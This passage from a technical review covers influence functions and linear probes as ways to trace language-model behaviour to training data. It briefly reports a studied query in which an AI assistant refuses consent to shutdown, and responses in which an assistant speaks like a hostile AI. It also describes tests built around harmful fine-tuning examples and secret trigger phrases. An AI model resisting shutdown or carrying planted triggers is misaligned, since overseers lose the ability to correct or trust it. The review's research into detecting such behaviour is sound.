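| Small language model, Penn Treebank | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

The rows can't be compared with each other because the models have different kinds of output. Within each row, nearly all of the disagreement is in the first three columns. Bae and colleagues call these "gaps" because they separate different questions about the model. Only linearisation and solver error are errors in approximating the PBRF. They are largest for the language model, where they make up about 5% of the total.

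The tiny errors are a little flattering. Removing one example under the PBRF hardly moves the model, so two descriptions of that movement can't be far apart. Correlations are a better test, because they show whether the estimates distinguish between examples. Here are the Spearman correlations between influence estimates and three yardsticks on MNIST:

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Continuing from trained parameters | PBRF |
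|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With so few deletions, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would often differ from zero by 0.2 or more, so the individual correlations are rough. The contrast between the columns is still clear. LeNet is the weakest case for the PBRF, although its Pearson correlation was 0.93. The estimates probably captured a few large effects well and ordered the small ones badly.

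Bae and colleagues' correlations with retraining are mostly worse than those Basu and colleagues reported in 2020, which included 0.51 for LeNet on MNIST, measured on the test image with the highest loss. One likely reason is that Basu and colleagues removed the training images with the highest influence scores, while Bae and colleagues removed random ones, most of which would have little effect. Bae and colleagues' paper did the most to defend influence functions, but it also gives some of the strongest evidence that they don't predict retraining.

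The agreement with the PBRF does not depend entirely on using the Gauss-Newton Hessian. For two-hidden-layer networks on four datasets, the Spearman correlations were between 0.91 and 0.94 with the Gauss-Newton Hessian and between 0.71 and 0.88 with the ordinary Hessian.

Bae and colleagues agreed with the 2020 paper that weight decay brings the estimates closer to retraining, but they found no strong relationship with depth. More damping reduced two parts of the disagreement with retraining, the linearisation and solver errors, but widened another, the proximity gap. Damping therefore makes the calculation more accurate but moves its target further from retraining.

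### Training as a random draw

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) still uses retraining as the standard, but compares distributions of trained models. Training twice on the same data, with different starting parameters and a different order of examples, gives two different models, so the paper treats a dataset as determining a distribution over models. It defines an example's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without that example in the dataset.

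Removing a data point can change how much retrained models disagree with one another, as well as their average prediction. In a small regression task, removing one point made the models disagree far more but had only a modest effect on the average. The largest shift in the average came from removing a different point.

Under this view, poor agreement with a single retrained model is expected if training is noisy. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this with a small network trained on data about the strength of concrete. The correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects was close to zero for individual runs, but it approached 0.9 as they averaged over more runs, into the hundreds, as expected if the method is good and individual runs are noisy.

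The method in that experiment was not influence functions, however. It was unrolled differentiation, a more expensive technique that follows the effect of an example through every step of training. Let r be the sensitivity of a parameter to lowering the example's weight. In one dimension, with step size η, curvature *h* and example gradient *g*, an average training step replaces r with

(1 − η*h*)r + η*g*.

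The first part is the old sensitivity, which fades as training pulls the parameter back towards the minimum. The second is the new effect of down-weighting the example. With η = 0.1, *h* = 2 and *g* = 6, r starts at 0, rises to 0.6, 1.08 and 1.46, and eventually settles at 3. The limit, 3, is *g*/*h*, the gradient divided by the curvature, which is the influence function in one dimension.

This requires positive curvature only in the valley where training ends up, so the whole loss need not be convex. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version for many parameters and randomly chosen batches of data, assuming that the step size shrinks at a suitable rate and that training settles into a local minimum fast enough.

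In flat directions, where *h* is zero, *r* grows at every step unless *g* is also zero, so the theorem assumes that the example's gradient has no component in those directions. Even then, the theorem leaves part of *r* undetermined. In the concrete experiment, that part hardly affected the predictions, and the correlation between unrolled differentiation and influence functions reached about 0.9 late in training.

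A second theorem derives influence functions without following the training steps. It models trained networks as random draws from a distribution that concentrates where the training loss is lowest. When the weight of one training example changes slightly, shifting each network by its influence function approximates the new distribution better than any other small, smooth shift.

These results are a better foundation than the original derivation, but the first theorem still assumes that training converges. Bae and colleagues dropped that assumption by changing the target to the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Neither result shows that influence functions predict the outcome of ordinary retraining for a network whose training stopped early.

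The experimental support is also indirect. Unrolled differentiation has a correlation of 0.9 with averaged retraining and another of 0.9 with influence functions. Even if both correlations had been measured on the same quantities, they would guarantee a correlation of only 0.62 between influence functions and retraining. When methods were tested on predicting changes in the spread of the retrained models, all except unrolled differentiation fell short.

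### Has the question changed to suit the method?

A sceptic could say that these papers rescue influence functions only by changing what they are meant to predict. Koh and Liang had offered the method as a way to predict the effect of removing training data, but its predictions were often wrong in deep networks. Bae and colleagues then worked out that the formula approximates the PBRF and tested it against that instead. Since the estimate is the derivative of the PBRF, the two must agree for very small changes in weight. The high correlations show that removing one example is a small enough change for the approximation to hold and that the solver is accurate enough, but they don't show that the PBRF is worth predicting.

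This objection is serious, and it matters more as the PBRF becomes an accepted standard for comparison. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better way to estimate the effect of removing a group of examples, but uses the PBRF as its reference instead of retraining. Its improved scores show that the method approximates the PBRF better, not that it better predicts the effect of deleting the group and retraining.

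The objection is much weaker against Mlodozeniec and colleagues. They still compare models trained with and without an example, and averaging over runs only makes the comparison measurable. Their standard is better than a single retraining for finding out what an example contributed, rather than how one run turned out.

Bae and colleagues also give a partial answer in an appendix. They continued training twice, once on all the data and once without the chosen example, and used the difference between the resulting parameters, which cancels much of the effect of training for longer. Both runs used the ordinary training loss, with no penalty for changing the outputs. On four datasets, the Spearman correlations with influence estimates were between 0.52 and 0.75, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for the usual continued training. So some of the improvement came from controlling for the extra training,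 which a careful test would do anyway. The further rise to between 0.71 and 0.88 came from switching to the PBRF.

### Which users need leave-one-out effects

Whether the new question is a good substitute depends on how someone will use the answer. A person who asks a company to remove their records from a model wants the model that would have existed without those records. The PBRF can't substitute for that model, because it penalises departures from outputs the original model learned while the records were in its training data.

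Assigning credit is harder. Sindlinger and colleagues list compensation for the owners of training data among the uses of attribution. Paying people for what their work contributed requires some comparison with models trained without it, which again rules out relying on the PBRF. But leave-one-out effects are not a fair basis for payment either. If a dataset contains two copies of a song, removing either one changes almost nothing, so neither copy would earn anything. A better scheme would remove groups of works and average over several training runs. Influence estimates are less dependable for groups, since Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more of the data.

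Someone looking for training text relevant to a model's answer has an easier task, because they need a ranking that puts useful candidates near the top and can read the candidates themselves. Bae and colleagues tested a similar use by giving random labels to 10% of their MNIST training images. Checking the 20% of images with the highest PBRF scores found over 80% of the mislabelled ones, and influence functions also beat random checking.

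Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, use the scores for steering, which means changing a language model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. They give more weight to the example texts that most strongly express a concept, and report that this reduces toxic output and increases truthfulness more than earlier methods of the same type. They test the scores by the results of the steering, so they don't need to know what would happen if they removed a text and retrained the model.

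These successes are better evidence than agreement with the PBRF, which cannot show that a high-scoring text is relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues found that high-scoring texts don't always contain the property they should explain. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) reports that there is still no universal consensus on how to interpret influence functions in neural networks.

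### How far the 2020 verdict was mistaken

Basu and colleagues were right to warn that influence functions poorly predict how a deep network changes when someone retrains it once without one of its training examples. Epifano and colleagues also saw agreement between the predictions and retraining decline on larger networks, and Bae and colleagues found even weaker agreement.

The 2020 paper mistakenly treated the disagreement as a measure of error in the estimates. It concluded that influence functions in deep learning are "fragile in general" and that the estimates for very deep and wide networks are "often erroneous". Its tests could not separate errors in the estimates from the effects of damping, unfinished training and random variation between runs, so the broader judgement that influence functions are inherently unreliable in neural networks was premature.

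The finding that influence functions are fragile may still be right for some large networks. The correlation of nearly 0.9 with averaged retraining came from a small network and an attribution method other than influence functions. Checking influence functions in the same way on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet could take hundreds of training runs for every photograph removed.

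## Influence functions in large language models

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and the AI company Anthropic, applied them to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They wanted to know which training texts had led a model to give a particular response, which they called the query.

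Two computations made influence functions hard to apply to large language models. LiSSA, the usual algorithm for multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian, can take thousands of steps and has to start again for every query. Scoring the training texts also required computing a gradient for each one.

### Making the Hessian affordable

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. The Hessian for this layer has a row and a column for each weight, so it has a trillion entries. The Hessian of the whole model also has entries for pairs of weights in different layers. EK-FAC sets these cross-layer entries to zero, which leaves one block per layer.

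It then shrinks each block. The gradient for the weight that connects input *j* to output *i* is *aⱼ* × *sᵢ*, where *aⱼ* is the activation at the input and *sᵢ* is the gradient of the loss at the output. For language models, the Gauss-Newton version of the Hessian equals the average product of two such gradients, provided that the model's own predictions supply the "correct" answers. The entry for two weights is therefore the average of

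*aⱼsᵢ* × *aₗsₖ*.

If the activations were independent of the output gradients, this average would split into two:

(average of *aⱼaₗ*) × (average of *sᵢsₖ*).

The first average is an entry in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix A, and the second is an entry in a matrix S of the same size. Together they contain two million numbers instead of a trillion. The full block is their Kronecker product, which contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S. Inverting it only requires inverting A and S. If V is a gradient arranged as a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, multiplying it by the inverse of the block gives S⁻¹VA⁻¹. The work of inverting a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its size, so inverting A and S takes about half a billion times less work than inverting the full block.

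The independence assumption is false, and the error can be large. Suppose that, for a single weight, *a* = 1 and *s* = 3 on half the texts, and *a* = 3 and *s* = 1 on the rest. The gradient is always 3, so the true curvature is 9. But *a*² and *s*² both average 5, so the factored estimate is 25. This overstates the curvature almost threefold and understates the weight's contribution to influence by the same factor.

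The eigenvalue correction, the "E" in EK-FAC, fixes this kind of error. It keeps the directions given by the eigenvectors of A and S but remeasures the average squared gradient along each one. In the example, it restores the 9. For the layer with a million weights, it needs another million numbers, which brings the total to three million. The correction can't help if the directions are wrong.

Damping is easy to add at this stage because it only adds a constant to the curvature along each direction. Grosse and colleagues set this constant to a tenth of the layer's average curvature. They calculated influence only for the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, and left out the attention layers, which carry information between words. For the largest model, they split A and S into two blocks each to save memory.

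### Searching the training text

A naive search would have computed gradients for the whole training corpus for every query. Each pass would have cost as much as training the model, or millions of dollars, so Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts.

The first was TF-IDF, a keyword filter that scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives more weight to rare words. They calculated influence only for the 10,000 texts with the highest scores. But the filter tends to remove texts that express the same idea in different words, and those were the texts they most wanted to find.

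The second shortcut was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many queries at the same time. This meant holding all the query gradients in memory, so they compressed them. A compressed gradient for the layer described above takes 64,000 numbers instead of a million, and the compression hardly changed the influence scores. Most of their results come from unfiltered scans of at least 10 million passages. That was only a fraction of the training text, so they probably missed some passages with even higher scores.

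### Agreement with the PBRF

To check the scores, Grosse and colleagues compared them with the PBRF, which measures how a model changes when one training example is given more weight and the model is kept close to its current parameters and outputs. Each comparison used 500 random training examples, first in small networks and then in the 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did and was far faster for several queries. Both agreed with it better than comparing gradients without the Hessian did.

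They did not compare the scores with the results of retraining, which would have taken too much compute and which, following Bae and colleagues, they did not consider the right target. Even the PBRF was hard to compute for the language model, so they approximated it with a long run of ordinary training steps. They reported no such comparison for the three larger models. They also acknowledged that they had not addressed whether the PBRF captures the effects of training that people care about. EK-FAC greatly reduced the compute needed for influence functions, but this check does not show that it made them better at predicting the effects of retraining.

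### What changed as the models grew

In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the response but had little to do with its subject; one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the second described a man dying of thirst in a desert.

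Another query was an arithmetic problem about a girl selling clips to her friends. For the smallest model, a top passage came from a lawsuit over the clips that were supposed to hold up an elevator. For the largest model, a top passage was a calculation of the average number of friends in a group of four girls.

These examples make the results look tidier than they were. Grosse and colleagues usually left out passages whose influence came from only a few words, because these often looked irrelevant. They did not know whether such passages were errors or real influences. Some of the printed examples ranked second, third or fourth. The researchers also hired people to read the top passages for seven queries, and these readers judged most of them relevant.

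A test with translated queries depends less on judging relevance. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown query and for a query about the composition of water, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same English passages again. In the smallest model, the passages had almost no influence on the translations. Their influence grew with model size, which suggests that larger models transfer more of what they learn between languages.

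The scores also depended on word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and asked the model to complete the sentence with the name. Training sentences had high influence when the name came after the description, even if the wording changed, but less when the name came first. Deleting the description from these reversed sentences made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Swapping the order of an English sentence and its Mandarin translation reduced influence at least tenfold. Influence functions describe only small changes around the final parameters, so a model could still learn to reverse a fact with longer training.

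In theory, a passage's score is the predicted change in the logarithm of the response's probability if training had included one more copy of the passage. One of the printed passages for the largest model scored 0.126, which would make the response about 13% more likely. Grosse and colleagues plotted the distribution of scores for eight queries, and no passage scored above 1. A score of 1 would multiply the probability by about 2.7. The model seems to have learned these responses from a great many texts, each with a small effect. As a check, they traced six famous quotations, and the top passages always contained the exact words. They found no clear copying of that kind in the assistant's ordinary responses.

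Grosse and colleagues drew a more tentative conclusion about responses in which the assistant spoke like a hostile AI. The top passages for the largest model were mostly science fiction and articles about the dangers of AI. This fits the idea that the assistant was imitating its training data rather than planning. But if a model had learned to plan, the influence might be spread over so many texts that none would stand out, and the researchers called their evidence weak.

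### Finding planted examples

The passages for the largest model look plausible, but a reader can find a connection between almost any two texts. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) set up tests with a known answer. They fine-tuned two models of about 7 billion parameters, training the finished models further on small datasets. They then tested whether influence scores could pick out the training examples of the same kind as the query.

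They tried LiSSA, a cheaper approximation called DataInf, and a comparison of gradients with no Hessian. As a baseline they simply looked for the training examples whose activations were most similar to those of the query. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example was of the expected kind in Llama 2, one of the two models:

| What the method had to match | Influence methods | Similar activations |
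|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 92.5–95% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions, five classes | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammar exercises, ten classes | 14–39% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problems, ten classes | 98–99% | 100% |
| One secret trigger phrase | 72–73% | 100% |
| Five secret trigger phrases | 26–42.6% | 100% |

When only 8% of the examples were harmful, picking one at random would have done slightly better than the influence methods. This is also the fairest of the tests, because the harmful examples certainly caused the behaviour. Fine-tuning on them raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 obeyed from 0.24% to about 91%, while harmless examples alone hardly changed it. In the emotion test, by contrast, a sentence from one class could plausibly help the model with another, so a mismatch is not necessarily an error.

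The baseline also has limits. With the same 8% mixture, the 20 training examples with the most similar activations included only about half of the 20 harmful ones in Llama 2 and 16% in the other model, Mistral, so using it to clean a dataset would leave many harmful examples in place.

One of the three reasons Li and colleagues gave for the failures was that the Hessian of a large model has few curved directions, so the damped inverse is nearly the same in every direction and adds nothing. Their results fit this, since LiSSA scored almost the same as the method with no Hessian. However, with damping of 0.1, the inverse is 10 in a flat direction but only about 0.1 in a direction with a curvature of 10. The gradients of training examples tend to lie in the curved directions, because those examples produce the curvature. The Hessian could therefore matter a good deal even if most directions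 are flat, and Grosse and colleagues found that it did.

The second reason was that fine-tuned models may not have converged. This is a problem for the original formula, but less so when the target is the PBRF.

Li and colleagues considered their third reason the most fundamental. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, although only harmful fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour much. They concluded that influence functions measure the wrong thing. But the formula for the influence on a query multiplies the change in the parameters by the gradient of the query's loss, so two changes of equal length can have very different scores if their directions differ.

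The explanations are therefore weaker than the results. The results are a good reason not to use LiSSA or DataInf to look for a few bad examples in a fine-tuning dataset. They don't show how well EK-FAC works on pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, because Li and colleagues tested neither EK-FAC nor pretraining. Grosse and colleagues had left fine-tuning out of their study and expected it to be harder.

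### Looking for the source of a fact

If a model correctly names Warsaw as the capital of Poland, a good attribution method should rank texts that state this fact among the most influential.

Tyler Chang and colleagues introduced a method called TrackStar for this purpose in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search that closely resembles the filter used by Grosse and colleagues. According to a review by Sindlinger and colleagues, BM25 was better at finding texts that state the fact. BM25 had also performed best in an earlier study by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on facts it did not already know. Laura Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and texts that supported the fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

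This is a poor record for anyone who wants a source to cite, since a keyword search takes far less computation and needs no access to the model. It is less clear that this is also a failure of attribution. A model might learn that Warsaw is the capital from many texts that mention Warsaw and the Polish government without ever stating the fact. Such texts would deserve a high influence score but a low score for stating the fact. Researchers would have to train a model without a given text to tell whether it helped indirectly or was scored highly by mistake.

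### Better Hessians, or none

Another possible reason for the poor results is that EK-FAC and its relatives approximate the Hessian too crudely. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough for the Hessian to be computed exactly, trained on 1,797 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits. They simplified the Hessian one step at a time, first replacing it with the Gauss-Newton version, then dropping the terms linking different layers, then introducing the Kronecker factors with the eigenvalue correction, and finally removing the correction.

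They checked the influence scores by retraining, using a much more robust test than removing a single example. They drew 100 random halves of the training data, trained 50 networks on each, and compared the average results with the scores' predictions. This took about 5,000 training runs for each setting.

More accurate approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better predictions. In an eight-layer network trained for 100 passes over the data, removing the eigenvalue correction caused 58% of the total error in approximating the Hessian. But the steps that add the most error to the Hessian do not always reduce predictive accuracy the most. After only 10 passes, replacing the Hessian with its Gauss-Newton version caused less than 4% of the error in the Hessian but 72% of the loss in predictive accuracy. After 1,000 passes, it caused 5% of the loss in predictive accuracy. The Gauss-Newton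 version matches the PBRF, so for a network early in training, agreement with the PBRF could be a poor guide to agreement with retraining.

Hong and colleagues give a good reason to keep improving the approximations, at least for small networks. They did not test transformers, the type of network used for language models, and they warn that the ranking of the methods may not carry over.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian altogether. They take the trained model, make many small random changes to its parameters, and record the losses on each training example and each query. The changes are not completely random, because they favour parameters with a low training loss that are close to the original ones. If the loss on a training example and the loss on a query tend to rise and fall together, extra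 weight on that example should lower the query's loss. The influence is minus the covariance of the two losses:

influence = −Cov(ℓ_train, ℓ_query).

A case with one parameter shows why this resembles the older formula. If the total curvature is *h*, including the pull towards the parameter's original value, the sampled values have a variance of 1/*h*. If the two losses have slopes *g* and *q*, a change in the parameter changes them by *g* and *q* times as much, so their covariance is about *gq*/*h*. The damped influence estimate is −*gq*/*h*, the negative product of the two gradients divided by the curvature. When the losses are curved, the covariance also includes effects that the linear formula misses.

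Unlike EK-FAC, Kreer and colleagues' method works for every type of layer. It also needs no equivalent of EK-FAC's preparatory stage, in which computation increases eightfold when layer width doubles. Instead, its computing time goes to running the model on all the training examples and queries after each sampled change. They therefore recommend EK-FAC for large numbers of queries, and their method for a few queries or for tracing individual words. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, their method linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three".

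They report that it matches the best existing influence methods at predicting the results of retraining. They also admit that sampling around a deep network is known to be difficult, and that nobody has a rigorous way to choose the settings that determine how far the samples spread. Those settings are part of the definition of the influence, so two researchers could get different scores without either making a mistake.

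### Training without the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues designed their experiment around a property they could remove from the training text. They trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the sentences they could identify as having the property. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because the removed sentences mattered for those queries. Then they looked for the removed sentences among the most influential ones for the first model.

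They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Four of the properties were grammatical. One was that words like "anymore" usually need a negation, so "I'm not playing anymore" is correct English but "I'm playing anymore" is not. Removing the sentences with such words cut the largest model's accuracy on this rule from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The other three grammatical properties were the agreement of words like "himself", word order in certain questions, and which quantities can follow "there are".

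The remaining properties were facts, such as the capital of a country, and these were much harder to remove. In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, removing the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, and many that mentioned only one, reduced accuracy from 18.8% to 15.1%. The full model got only 52 facts right that the model trained without those sentences got wrong. Another 261 such facts came from a model trained on Wikipedia.

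The experiment compared three ways of handling the Hessian: leaving it out, approximating it as TrackStar does, and approximating it with K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. Sindlinger and colleagues left out the correction because it had brought no clear benefit in their trials, although Hong and colleagues found a benefit on digits. The baseline was again BM25.

Each query paired a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one, and the training sentences were ranked by the difference in influence between the two. In most cases, sentences with the property being tested scored higher on average than the others. The results were weaker for the ten most influential sentences. The share that had the property reached 86% for "there are", 51% for questions and for words like "anymore", and 30% for words like "himself". For facts, it was at most 35% in the general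 model and 26% in the Wikipedia model.

K-FAC was best for grammar and TrackStar for facts. Leaving out the Hessian gave the worst results overall. BM25 scored 100% on words like "himself", equalled the best influence method on questions, and scored lower everywhere else. Its lower score on facts does not overturn the earlier results, because when BM25 compares "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany", the shared words cancel out, leaving it to search for "France". It did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues gave it only the correct sentence.

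Most users can only use the simpler ranking, which doesn't require an incorrect sentence, because they have a model's response but no matching incorrect one. The influence methods gave fairly similar results without the incorrect sentence for facts, sentences with "there are", and questions, but they needed it for words like "anymore" and "himself".

Many of the sentences without the property were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. A more likely fault is that about a fifth of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a verb, such as a place name and a date at the head of a news report. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to their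 own adjustment for the size of the gradients, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

Influence functions often rank related sentences higher than chance would explain, but a user cannot assume that each sentence in a top-ten list taught the model the thing in question. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and their largest was far smaller than the models people use. They never trained a model without the related sentences, so they could not tell whether those sentences had helped.

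### Removing the indirect evidence

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 rules of English grammar in language models with 67 million parameters, trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each rule, they used EK-FAC to rank all the sentences by influence and set aside those that showed the rule directly. They then removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from the same starting parameters with the data in the same order.

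For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length with similarly common words. They repeated everything with five different starting points and measured accuracy on test sentences that were not used in the ranking.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 rules and all five starting points. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It also lowered accuracy more than removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest and, for the five rules with enough direct examples to compare, more than removing 60,000 direct examples. Removing the influential sentences for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points, but on other rules by only 0.3.

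Many of the removed sentences had part of the relevant structure. One rule concerns which noun "themselves" refers to when the subject contains a relative clause ("patients who can sell some couch"). An influential sentence for this rule was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the pronoun and a plural subject but no relative clause. For the 11 rules where the comparison was possible, the removed sentences met the structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as the random ones.

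Dai and colleagues' results are the best evidence so far that influence scores identify what a language model learned from. They retrained the models, which answers the objection that researchers had replaced retraining with an easier test. Their results also change how to read those of Sindlinger and colleagues, because a sentence without the target property can be a correct answer.

However, the largest losses were mostly for rules that the models had barely learned, including one on which they scored only 31% before any removal. For these, removing sentences may only have shifted a shaky preference about the artificial test sentences. Dai and colleagues also caution that the scores may not predict how large the effect of a removal will be. And removing a group of 60,000 sentences can do more harm than removing a random group even if many of the 60,000 are irrelevant.

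### Which uses the evidence supports

Influence functions came back mainly because researchers found a different use for them. Grosse and colleagues used them to look for the texts behind a model's behaviour and to form ideas about how it generalises, rather than to predict the effect of removing a training example. The method had also changed, but EK-FAC reduced the computation it needed much more than it changed its accuracy. Diagnosing the faults in the earlier tests helped too, because it gave researchers a reason to continue despite the poor agreement with retraining.

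The evidence supports using influence functions to study how models generalise, if researchers then test what they find. The grammar study tested its findings by retraining, and the experiment with Zorald Pfaff did so in part by varying one sentence at a time. The evidence also supports using the scores to select large groups of training texts that matter for some ability, although the direct tests of this involved small models. Dai and colleagues point to work by Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues that found correlated effects of training data in small and large models, so the result may well extend to larger ones. But Grosse and colleagues found that the influential texts change as models grow, and nobody has repeated the grammar experiment at 52 billion parameters.

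A keyword search is the better first choice for finding a document that states a fact, and comparing activations has the better record when someone suspects that a fine-tuning dataset contains a few harmful examples.

Influence scores are not a sound basis for paying the owners of training data or for blaming a particular text. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame. Such decisions depend on individual texts. The 2020 finding that influence functions poorly predict the effect of removing a single example in deep networks has not been overturned for language models, and the successful test removed 60,000 sentences at a time.

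## Linear probes, the doubts about them and the turn to sparse autoencoders

Influence functions trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Researchers use linear probes, by contrast, to look for properties of an input in the model's activations.

### Building a probe

Suppose a company wants to detect harmful requests. It collects requests that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, runs each one through the model, and records the activations at one layer. The model itself stays fixed. The company then fits a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and turns the total into a probability:

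score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*,

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

For a layer with only two activations, a probe might have weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. A request with activations (1.0, 0.5) then scores 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, which means a probability of 0.73 that it is harmful. A request with activations (0.2, 0.6) scores 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.7, a probability of 0.33. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

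Fitting the probe means finding the weights and bias that make the correct labels as probable as possible. If the first request is harmful and the second harmless, their losses are −ln 0.73 = 0.31 and −ln 0.67 = 0.40, and training lowers the average loss. The loss is bowl-shaped, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The last step is to test the probe on new requests.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They attached probes to the layers of a ResNet50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of the test photographs. The error fell to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

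A network's layers cannot add information about a photograph that was not in the pixels, but they can rearrange it until a linear classifier can use it. A probe therefore measures how accessible a property is, and a failed probe does not show that the information is missing. High accuracy can also mislead. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, the layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

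### The probe may have learned the task itself

At about the same time, language researchers also began using probes to test whether a network had learned grammar, for example whether its activations for a word showed that the word was a noun. Many used small neural networks as probes instead of linear classifiers, but a flexible enough probe might learn the grammar from the labelled examples it was trained on.

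Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure the risk that a probe simply memorises its task. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they created a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label, so that "cat" might get label 17 wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which label went with which word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

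| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A probe can still rely on memorisation when tested on new sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. The large neural probe could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. However, the control task shows only that the probe could have memorised the parts of speech, not that it did.

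Selectivity also distinguished a trained layer from an untrained network more clearly than accuracy did. A linear probe got 96.6% of parts of speech right from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network, so accuracy alone would suggest that training had taught that layer almost nothing. Selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

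This criticism weakened the case for complex probes far more than for linear ones, which were the most selective that Hewitt and Liang tested. But at finding which other word each word depends on grammatically, the simpler bilinear probe reached only 89.0%, compared with 92.3% for a neural probe with one hidden layer, so some of the information may not have been available in linear form.

Other researchers disagreed about how to account for a probe's complexity. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. This is reasonable for measuring the total amount of information, but less so for finding out what the network has made easy to use. *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposed reporting accuracy and complexity together, since researchers can game either one alone. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov combined the two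 in a single number, the length of the shortest code that would transmit the labels to someone who already had the activations.

Pimentel and colleagues also proposed scrambling the activations instead of the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) reports that the two controls are equivalent as long as the scrambling is random. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74% on random labels and so looked unselective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone, since the activations may also help.

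Control tasks remained in use after these disputes. In 2026 Barez and colleagues still presented them as the way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the network. Another 2026 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapts them to probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will help solve a task when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. Comparing the probes with ones trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position controls for this. The real probes beat the shuffled-label probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC.

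### The network may not use the information

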